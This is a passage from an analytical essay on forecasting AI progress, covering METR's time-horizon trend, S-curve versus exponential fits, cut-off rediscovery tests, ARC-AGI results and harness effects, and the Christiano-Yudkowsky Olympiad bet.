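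Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence of how often the agents succeed, since they would occur 5% of the time even if the agents succeeded on 78% of such projects. The agents also started with a question that experts had chosen, so even two successes would not have shown that AI can work out which questions are worth asking. Still, the agents' engineering was sound and their research unconvincing, as one would expect if AI could speed up the testing of other people's ideas before it could come up with good ideas of its own.

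Better AI could also add to the research effort that produces better AI. In the formula from Bloom and his co-authors, if research effort S grows in proportion to the technology's level A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Progress then speeds up when β is below 1 and slows down when it is above 1. It would accelerate at the value for chips, 0.2, and fade at the value for the US economy, 3.4. This applies to a technology that people can keep improving along one measure. Such a feedback loop could take language models to their limits faster without helping anyone find the next paradigm, though companies would then have to start looking for one sooner.

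Scientists' use of AI may be narrowing what they study. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes a study in *Nature* of more than 40 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics, and the researchers who followed it up engaged with one another over 20% less. The proposed explanation is that AI works best where data are abundant, so its users gather around the same well-documented problems.

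These figures cover four decades, so much of the AI in them is older and simpler than today's agents, and scientists who take up AI may have preferred popular problems anyway. A contraction of 5% is also small beside a threefold increase in output. If AI tripled the number of attempts and made them only slightly less varied, the total search could still be wider. The greater risk for AI research is that the most abundant data are about transformers. Agents trained on thousands of papers about transformers, and judged by benchmarks that suit transformers, would be likely to suggest another adjustment to the transformer.

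### Asking a model to rediscover the past

A cut-off test would show more directly whether AI can originate ideas. Developers train a model only on texts written before a discovery, then see whether the model can make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested ending the training data at 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

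This test is attractive because the right answer is known but the model can't have read it, so sceptics would find a clean success hard to explain away. When a current model proposes a new theory of physics, experts may need years to judge it, and when it explains an old one, it may just be repeating a textbook.

A few groups have built models of the required kind, mainly for historians. The *History LLMs* project trained models called Ranke-4B on 80 billion tokens (short pieces of text), with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many. A model trained on so little text may fail at physics because it is weak, and that failure would be almost no evidence about language models in general. Developers can't collect enough text to fix this, because people before 1911 wrote far less than the modern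 web contains, and much of what they wrote was never digitised or was scanned badly.

The opposite problem is leakage, in which later knowledge gets into the training data. A library may list a book under its original date even though the scanned copy has a modern preface. Developers often use examples written by present-day people or models to teach a model to hold a conversation, and these examples can introduce modern ideas. The person who runs the test can also leak the answer through the question, since asking whether gravity might be a property of space and time gives away the hardest part.

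Even a small chance that the answer leaked makes a model's success much weaker evidence of originality. Suppose a model that can originate ideas has a 20% chance of making a particular discovery, and one that can't has a 1% chance of stumbling on it. Without leakage, a success would favour originality by 20 to 1, and a failure would count against it by only 1.2 to 1. If there is also a 10% chance that the answer leaked and guaranteed success, a success favours originality by 2.6 to 1.

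The choice of discovery also matters. Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model with a 1911 cut-off would start with part of the solution and a strong hint about whose papers to read. A 1904 cut-off would be fairer but harder. Testers would also have to count wrong answers, since a model that produces 10,000 theories, only one of them correct, leaves most of the work to whoever has to find the correct one. A fair test would limit the model to a few proposals and make it rank them.

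AI's own history may suit the test better than physics does. Developers could train a model only on text collected before June 2017, when the transformer paper appeared. The web was already huge by then, and dating errors would be rarer because archives record when they copied each page. The transformer would be a modest target, because researchers had been using attention in translation systems since 2014. But testers could try advances of different sizes and see where the model starts to fail.

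The testers could also accept any design that beat the best methods of early 2017 by about as much as the transformer did, whether or not it looked like a transformer. An AI agent can train small networks to test its proposals, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that even a small transformer needed about an eighth of the computing power of an LSTM. This test would avoid giving the model hints or rewarding it for repeating history, but it would miss designs whose advantage appears only at large scale.

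## What capability trends can and cannot show

Nobody has yet run a convincing rediscovery test, but anyone can look up how fast the leading AI models are improving. However, a steady trend can have several causes. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania described how a series of breakthroughs could have produced METR's trend, and how that trend would end if the breakthroughs stopped.

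### Several S-curves multiplied together

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) divide an AI system's ability into two parts, the pre-trained base model and the reasoning that developers add afterwards, and model each as an S-curve. They multiply the two to get overall capability, because reasoning amplifies what a base model can do and is useless without one. On their account, base models levelled off and reasoning then drove further gains, so people who looked only at overall capability saw one continuous rise.

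They also prove a theorem about any number of such technologies. Let σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, is at x = 0. If k technologies have inflection points spaced α apart, capability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

For α of at least 2, f grows like e^(kx) before time 0, which is ordinary exponential growth. Between the first and last inflection points, it is roughly

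f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1, its maximum. Capability keeps multiplying until the last technology levels off, then stops growing.

The growth isn't perfectly steady, though. With k technologies, the growth rate falls by 1/k of its original value each time one passes its inflection point. With four technologies and an initial doubling time of six months, the doubling time would lengthen to 8 months, then 12, then 24, and then growth would end. This is because all the S-curves in the product are already rising at the beginning, so reasoning adds to growth long before anyone invents it.

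The formula that Ge and colleagues fit to METR's data is more realistic:

horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the S-curve for base models, r is the S-curve for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. A model without reasoning training has r equal to zero, so the bracket equals 1 until reasoning arrives and then rises towards 1 + γ₂.

A series of breakthroughs, each of which eventually levels off, can produce a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Suppose each breakthrough eventually makes the time horizon ten times as long, and one arrives every two years. The horizon then doubles about every seven months on average, which matches METR's long-run figure. Nobody could tell from the chart that a breakthrough was the last one until its gains levelled off.

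Ge and colleagues therefore interpret METR's extrapolation as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, which they consider reasonable but not guaranteed.

### How they fitted the curves

The data were METR's time horizons for 15 models that led the field, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The table gives each curve's average squared error and, in the last column, its square root, a typical error in minutes.

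| Curve | Inflection point | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 6 June 2025 | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning S-curves | 21 November 2024 (base), 6 June 2026 (reasoning) | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | None | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | Not given | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning exponentials | None | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

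Squared error in minutes, the measure on which the single S-curve looks clearly best, gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. If one curve predicts 3 hours 36 minutes for a model with a three-hour horizon, it is 20% too high. If another predicts 40 minutes for a model with a four-minute horizon, its prediction is ten times the actual value. Both miss by 36 minutes, so they get the same penalty. A curve can therefore be very wrong about the models of 2019 to 2023 and still score well if it passes close to those of 2025, which an S-curve's nearly straight middle can easily do.

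METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for every model. The exponential then scored worse than an S-curve on an error measure that only the S-curve had been fitted to minimise.

The bottom row of the table confirms that the scores depend on how the curves were fitted as well as on their shapes. The formula in that row becomes METR's exponential if the contribution from reasoning is zero, so its best possible fit can't be worse than METR's. Yet its error is eight times as large, because Ge and colleagues chose its settings to match the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to minimise the error in the table.

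They acknowledge most of these problems. They tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, some of their formulas have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison of errors unfair. They also say that multiplying base and reasoning ability needs much more validation. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

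The inflection point for reasoning deserves even more caution because it falls more than six months after the last model in the data, so nobody had observed reasoning slow down. The date comes from assuming an S-curve and fitting it to data from the early part. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. This is right, but for the same reason METR's good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling above the data.

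### How the forecasts fared

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, puts that of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. METR's figure for GPT-5, released that August, is 2 hours 17 minutes. The single S-curve has its inflection point in June, between the two releases, which suggests a time horizon of about two hours at that point. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

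At least one model had already passed that ceiling when the paper appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, with a horizon of about five hours. It added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, on 20 February 2026, 11 days after the preprint's date.

Alexander ridiculed the forecast on Astral Codex Ten. He put it first in a list of wrong predictions that a trend would flatten, ahead of repeated predictions that solar power's growth would slow. He wrote that all exponential growth must end, but not necessarily "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He argued that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what drives AI progress and explain where existing models go wrong, or accept the Lindy estimate that the trend will continue for about as long as it already has.

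His criticism of the single S-curve is fair, but it is less fair to the version with separate curves for base models and reasoning. That version gave roughly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until 3 July 2026, so a surprisingly good model in February couldn't be evidence for one over the other. Opus 4.6 exceeded both forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recalls her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The older trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by then. Opus 4.6 was halfway there in February, much sooner than either Ge and colleagues or METR's older trend had implied.

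The two forecasts differ more after July. If base models had nearly levelled off by June 2026 and reasoning was at half its ceiling, the horizon could at most about double from there. At the seven-month pace, o3's 110-minute horizon would have grown to around seven hours by that June, which puts the ceiling of the combined curve at no more than about 15 hours. This figure is rough, but the forecast can be tested against it.

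### Where the measure stops working

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the model's estimated time horizon as at least 16 hours. The measure therefore stopped being reliable two months before the forecasts diverged, and at about the level where the combined S-curve would have flattened.

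Cotra, who works at METR, says the estimates had become so uncertain because METR had few very long tasks and, for many of them, could only guess how long a person would need. The best models were also close to solving every task in the set. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12, which equals over two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. Errors this large could hide either a plateau or a sharp acceleration.

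Repeated attempts at the same few long tasks add little information, so METR needs more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. When a model tried the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

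Nguyen and Fithian also examined the assumption that makes the time horizon meaningful, that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. They modeled a model's chance of success on a task as depending on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, then compared the difficulties with how long the tasks took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

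Nguyen and Fithian's results don't support the plateau forecast. Their method changed estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and barely changed those for the strongest models. Their ability scores, once rescaled, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth.

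Nguyen and Fithian's finding matters more for future measurements, because they saw no reason to expect the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI to stay the same beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks then covered. A task that takes a person 100 hours may be far harder for AI than one that takes 10, or it may be mostly more of the same work. If METR adds longer tasks that are easy for their length, the measured time horizon will rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. If the new tasks are unusually hard for their length, the horizon will appear to stall.

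### The November 2026 update

METR did add longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The table lists this alongside earlier readings, including two from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

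| Reading | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A working week is well over twice the 15-hour ceiling. The growth rate also rose, when it should have been falling if base models had levelled off in 2024 and reasoning was about to do the same. The new tasks may not be comparable with the old ones, since METR only estimated how long people would need for them. But a plateau at 15 hours would still be possible only if the new tasks were much easier than their length suggests.

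The missed forecast doesn't refute the whole theory, because Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived. A supporter can say that one did arrive in 2026 and count the missed forecast as evidence for breakthroughs. To keep the theory from fitting every result, its supporters would have to define a breakthrough beforehand and say how they would recognise one without looking at the trend.

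One predicted slowdown has also yet to appear in the data. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much reinforcement learning from the same budget, but it can only do this once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total spending. The November figure is still about tenfold a year, though the predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

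The new results are less impressive for work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so the time horizon may mostly measure how far developers can take that method.

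The blogger Ramez Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on work inside the company. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. A few months of one company's data can't establish a trend. But if the difference lasts, forecasters who agree about every point on METR's chart could still disagree about whether AI is on course for AGI.

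### A second index with a break in it

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate is about 15 points a year, so the earlier one was about 8.

OpenAI released o1-preview five months after the break, which makes it harder to attribute the change to reasoning training. Something else, such as better data or more spending, may have caused the acceleration, and reasoning training may only have continued it. That would fit the view that progress comes from many sources and doesn't depend on the occasional new paradigm.

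But the dating method may have put the break too early. Epoch AI's break is the point where a flatter line meets a steeper one. Suppose the score rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points when reasoning arrived, and then rose by 15 points a year. The steeper line, extended backwards, would meet the flatter one in April, five months before the jump. A small jump is therefore enough to explain the gap, so the date is only weak evidence against reasoning as the cause.

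The pace since then has been steady. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 a year. If reasoning had begun to level off in June 2026, the rise should have started to slow, but Astra came out only three months later, which is too soon to see much of a slowdown.

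A steady overall score can also hide uneven progress. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. At the current pace, the six points between Astra's two scores equal about five months of progress.

Anthropic's own version of the index appears to have a second break. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate for models from all developers together was 1.4.

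The shape of this break depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. That pattern would look like the result of one discovery. When the company's unreleased models are included, the rate itself seems to have risen.

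METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal.

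### Why an unbroken trend fits both views

Capability trends have what statisticians call an identification problem. Different causes would produce the same data, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. A horizon that doubles every seven months could come from steady scaling of one method, or from a tenfold breakthrough every two years. Even if each breakthrough took full effect in a day, the horizon would rise in steps that stayed within a factor of about 3.2 of a steady exponential trend. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is wider than that. In practice, developers take months or years to exploit a new method, which smooths out the steps.

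Both explanations fit the past trend, but they lead to different forecasts. If scaling produced the trend, the trend should continue as long as companies can keep increasing their spending. If breakthroughs produced it, and they arrive at random once every two years on average, there is a 37% chance that none arrives in the next two years, in which case progress would fall below the trend.

A long straight trend is evidence against the version of the breakthrough explanation in which large breakthroughs arrive at random, because random arrivals should sometimes bunch together and sometimes leave long gaps. At an average of one every two years, the chance of exactly one in each of three successive two-year periods is only 5%. Scaling, or a large number of small innovations, would produce a smooth line much more reliably. The contrast is somewhat weaker than the 5% implies, because other patterns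 of arrival would also look fairly straight once developers had spread out the gains, and people tend to publicise the measures that give straight lines.

But Alexander's argument that companies switch methods once scaling stops working also predicts a smooth line, because breakthroughs would then arrive roughly when they are needed. A straight trend is therefore consistent with both the view that there is nothing left to discover and the view that companies will take up new discoveries once they need them.

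### Splitting the gains by method

The most useful additional data would show how much each method contributed. OpenAI recently published some data of this kind, the log-perplexity of its base models before any reasoning training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 was very large.

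These figures support half of Ge and colleagues' account. Base models did level off, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after the base model was complete. If so, a new method kept the trend going when the old one had stalled, as Alexander's argument requires. But base models then started improving again, which is inconsistent with a single S-curve, so the leveling off was a pause and not the lasting plateau that had been forecast.

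The evidence covers only one company, OpenAI, which admits that it tested the models on little text. The way its models divide text into pieces also changed during the period. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Perplexity also can't show why base models improved again. OpenAI may have trained much larger ones or found better methods, as Brockman implied in his remarks about its research.

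An experiment could separate the effects of scaling from those of new methods. Suppose a 2024 model has a one-hour time horizon and a 2026 model has a 16-hour one. The company that built them could train another model by the 2024 method with the 2026 model's computing power. If that model reached 12 hours, most of the gain would have come from scaling, and if it reached only two hours, most would have come from new methods. The company would need to repeat this at several sizes, because some methods, like the transformer, gain more from scale than others. It could also compare each base model with and without reasoning training to see whether that training still adds as much as it did in 2024.

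Researchers would also need to know how much work went into each gain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress can speed up because companies put in more research effort or because the same effort starts to yield more, as when reinforcement learning began to produce results. A promising new method would produce larger gains from the same effort for a while. If gains grew only in line with the number of people, AI agents and experiments, added effort would have sustained the trend.

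A company could publish, without revealing much, the computing power used for pre-training and for reinforcement learning in each of its old models, along with the model's score after each stage. Forecasters who think breakthroughs sustain the trend should expect one method's gains to shrink as another's grow. Those who credit scaling should expect each method to keep raising scores at a steady rate as it gets more computing power.

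## Benchmarks and bets meant to expose the limits of current methods

Outsiders can't break the companies' gains down by method, but they can name something that current methods supposedly can't do and wait to see whether an AI does it. Several such tests have already finished. A pass is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the old method was better than the sceptic thought or that a new method had arrived in the meantime.

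### Puzzles that bigger models barely improved on

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of his ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) contrast ARC-AGI with benchmarks that reward skill at tasks a system can prepare for.

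Chollet expected scaling to help little with the puzzles because he thinks an LLM stores millions of small programs, fetches the one that matches the prompt and runs it. In his account, more training adds more programs, but a puzzle with a new rule requires the solver to combine old programs into a new one on the spot. The scores fitted this account for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, while brute-force search without a language model could reach up to 50%.

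In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest its organizers described as an experiment to find out whether AGI needs new ideas. According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, to win the $600,000 grand prize, a program had to solve 85% of a private set of puzzles within 12 hours, without internet access, and its developers had to publish the code. These rules prevented anyone from winning by renting a giant model. By December, the best score on the private set had risen from 33% to 55.5%.

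That month, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a different set of 100 unpublished puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. Its failure rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, a relative drop of about 9% for each doubling of computing power. The two settings cost about $26 and $4,560 a puzzle, whereas a person would do one for about $5. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

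### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used puzzles that were harder for AI. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. Scores depend partly on how many actions a player takes, so a system that succeeds only after extensive trial and error does badly.

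| Version | Earlier best score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% or 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | Under a year |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 6 months |

The first row leaves out the contest entries and the brute-force programs, which did better than GPT-4o.

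Small teams caught up too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in the contest's ARC-AGI-2 track rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. Their programs are open source and run offline, so solving these puzzles doesn't require a company's budget, at least once others have shown that AI can do it.

Many headlines gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%, but the score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

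With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Most of its failures on the Standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of earlier work rather than from failing to understand the games. The Standard figures are the better ones for comparing models over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large jump over Sol's.

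### Did the old method suffice, or had a new one arrived?

How strongly a passed benchmark counts against sceptics of current methods depends on how likely they thought a new paradigm was. Suppose one forecaster thinks existing methods are enough and gives a benchmark a 60% chance of being passed within a year. Another thinks only a new paradigm could pass it. If the second forecaster sees a 10% chance of such a paradigm arriving in time, a pass favours the first by 6 to 1. If the second sees a 50% chance, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. A pass is therefore strong evidence against people who think current methods have reached their limits and nothing will replace them soon, but weak evidence against people like Alexander, who expect replacements to come quickly.

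Results on ARC-AGI-1 suggest that o3's gains came from a new method. Scores rose 5 points in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, then about 70 points within months with o3. Chollet concluded that nobody could have got this result by giving GPT-4 more computing power, which is plausible. He also concluded that "architecture is everything", which goes too far, since he could only guess how o3 worked and reasoning training can leave a model's architecture unchanged.

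Results on the later versions of ARC-AGI better support the view that existing methods can go a long way. Reasoning models were already available in May 2025, when the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. Unless companies have kept a new method secret, they reached 92.5% by improving one they already had. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so better software around an existing model closed the gap.

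But people could still dispute what to call these improvements. Faisal credits the 2026 results partly to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt while they work on a puzzle. Someone who, like Marcus, expects AI to need a merger of deep learning and symbolic methods could count that as support for this view.

### What Chollet said before and after

Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* recounts a 2024 podcast interview in which Chollet called LLMs a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years. He later wrote that o3 fixed the fundamental limitation of LLMs, and he presented this as confirmation that progress needs new ideas, not as a change of mind. His position is consistent if "LLM" means a model without reasoning training, but many people who heard him call LLMs a dead end would have counted o3 as an LLM.

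Chollet said in advance that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to AGI, and that o3 differed in two ways from the system he had in mind. The model reasoned in ordinary language instead of writing programs it could run and check, and he believed it depended on human-written examples of reasoning. He also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power. OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one he had tested, but the released version's score of 3.0% in May 2025 suggests he was right about the difficulty. He didn't say how long the benchmark would last.

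Chollet's 2024 criterion for AGI was that people could no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. For its next benchmarks, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement. Ordinary people can't easily do either. If ARC Prize can't find any more tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, Chollet's criterion will have been met, and he would have to accept that or explain why he no longer uses it.

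ARC Prize said plainly that another of its hypotheses had not held up for the leading models. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI eventually solved. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether AI will advance gradually or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for an event they would predict differently. Yudkowsky named outcomes he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could have collected his winnings only just before the end of the world. Yudkowsky also suggested someone spending $10 trillion to train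 one model, but Christiano didn't expect that before AI had become dangerous. They couldn't find an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, that they clearly disagreed about, and that could be resolved in time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at some point from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, while four years without one would favour Christiano's by only about 1.1 to 1.

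Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He gave gold only an 8% chance, so by these numbers, four years without one should have lowered his 2040 forecast by just over one percentage point.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI did not enter and tested its model separately. Christiano accepted that he had lost. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest, and he had said in advance that gold without it would change his mind somewhat less.

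Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, warned that a gold medal for AlphaProof, Google's specialised mathematics system, might reveal nothing if the problems didn't require much creativity. A gold or silver medal for a language model would at least show that such models were improving. Language models did win gold, but the improvement was modest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses a US team coach's difficulty ratings, on which 50 means "brutal". The models solved five problems rated 5 to 25 but failed to solve the sixth, rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The models mainly showed new reliability, because they wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and could submit only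 one answer to each problem.

People read the 2025 IMO gold results in the same two ways as ARC-AGI. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes OpenAI researchers who said that their result had required a research breakthrough, including new general techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI mentions a professor who claimed to have reached gold with the public version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by adding software, without further training. Nobody had independently verified that claim. If it is right, a publicly available model already had the ability.

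The bet settled little about new paradigms. Christiano had said in advance that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He also said the result would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. Nor would it reveal much about extrapolating trends, he said, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. When the bet resolved, one reader admitted losing track of which views had led to the disagreement.

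Even a bet on the right question would have to be one of many. Moving someone from 10 to 1 against a view to 10 to 1 in favour takes seven independent results that each favour it by 2 to 1. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another bet, in which Michael Vassar asked his opponent how to make winning such bets change people's minds. The Olympiad forecasts suggest that most people change their minds before the result. Mowshowitz quotes median forecasts that put the first AI gold in 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 as of July 2022, and 2026 as of July 2024.

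### Learning on the job

People who expect AI to need a new paradigm have proposed other tests, several of which concern learning after a model's release. Byrnes expects LLMs to struggle with work that depends on many interconnected facts that aren't on the internet, such as the history and quirks of one company's software. A model has to hold such facts in its context window, and he doesn't expect it ever to handle large numbers of them well. He has set no deadline, and he says some kinds of long task wouldn't change his mind, so METR's week-long tasks may not count if a newcomer could do them without months of background.

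A fair test would put an AI to work in one organisation for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy that has read the same documents. If the experienced copy did no better, it would have learned nothing on the job beyond what was in its notes. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence on a much smaller scale. Astra invented a compact notation for recording what it knew about a game, and when it could run code, it wrote small software libraries for individual games. Notes and tools can evidently substitute for memory to some extent, but these games are short and their rules never change.

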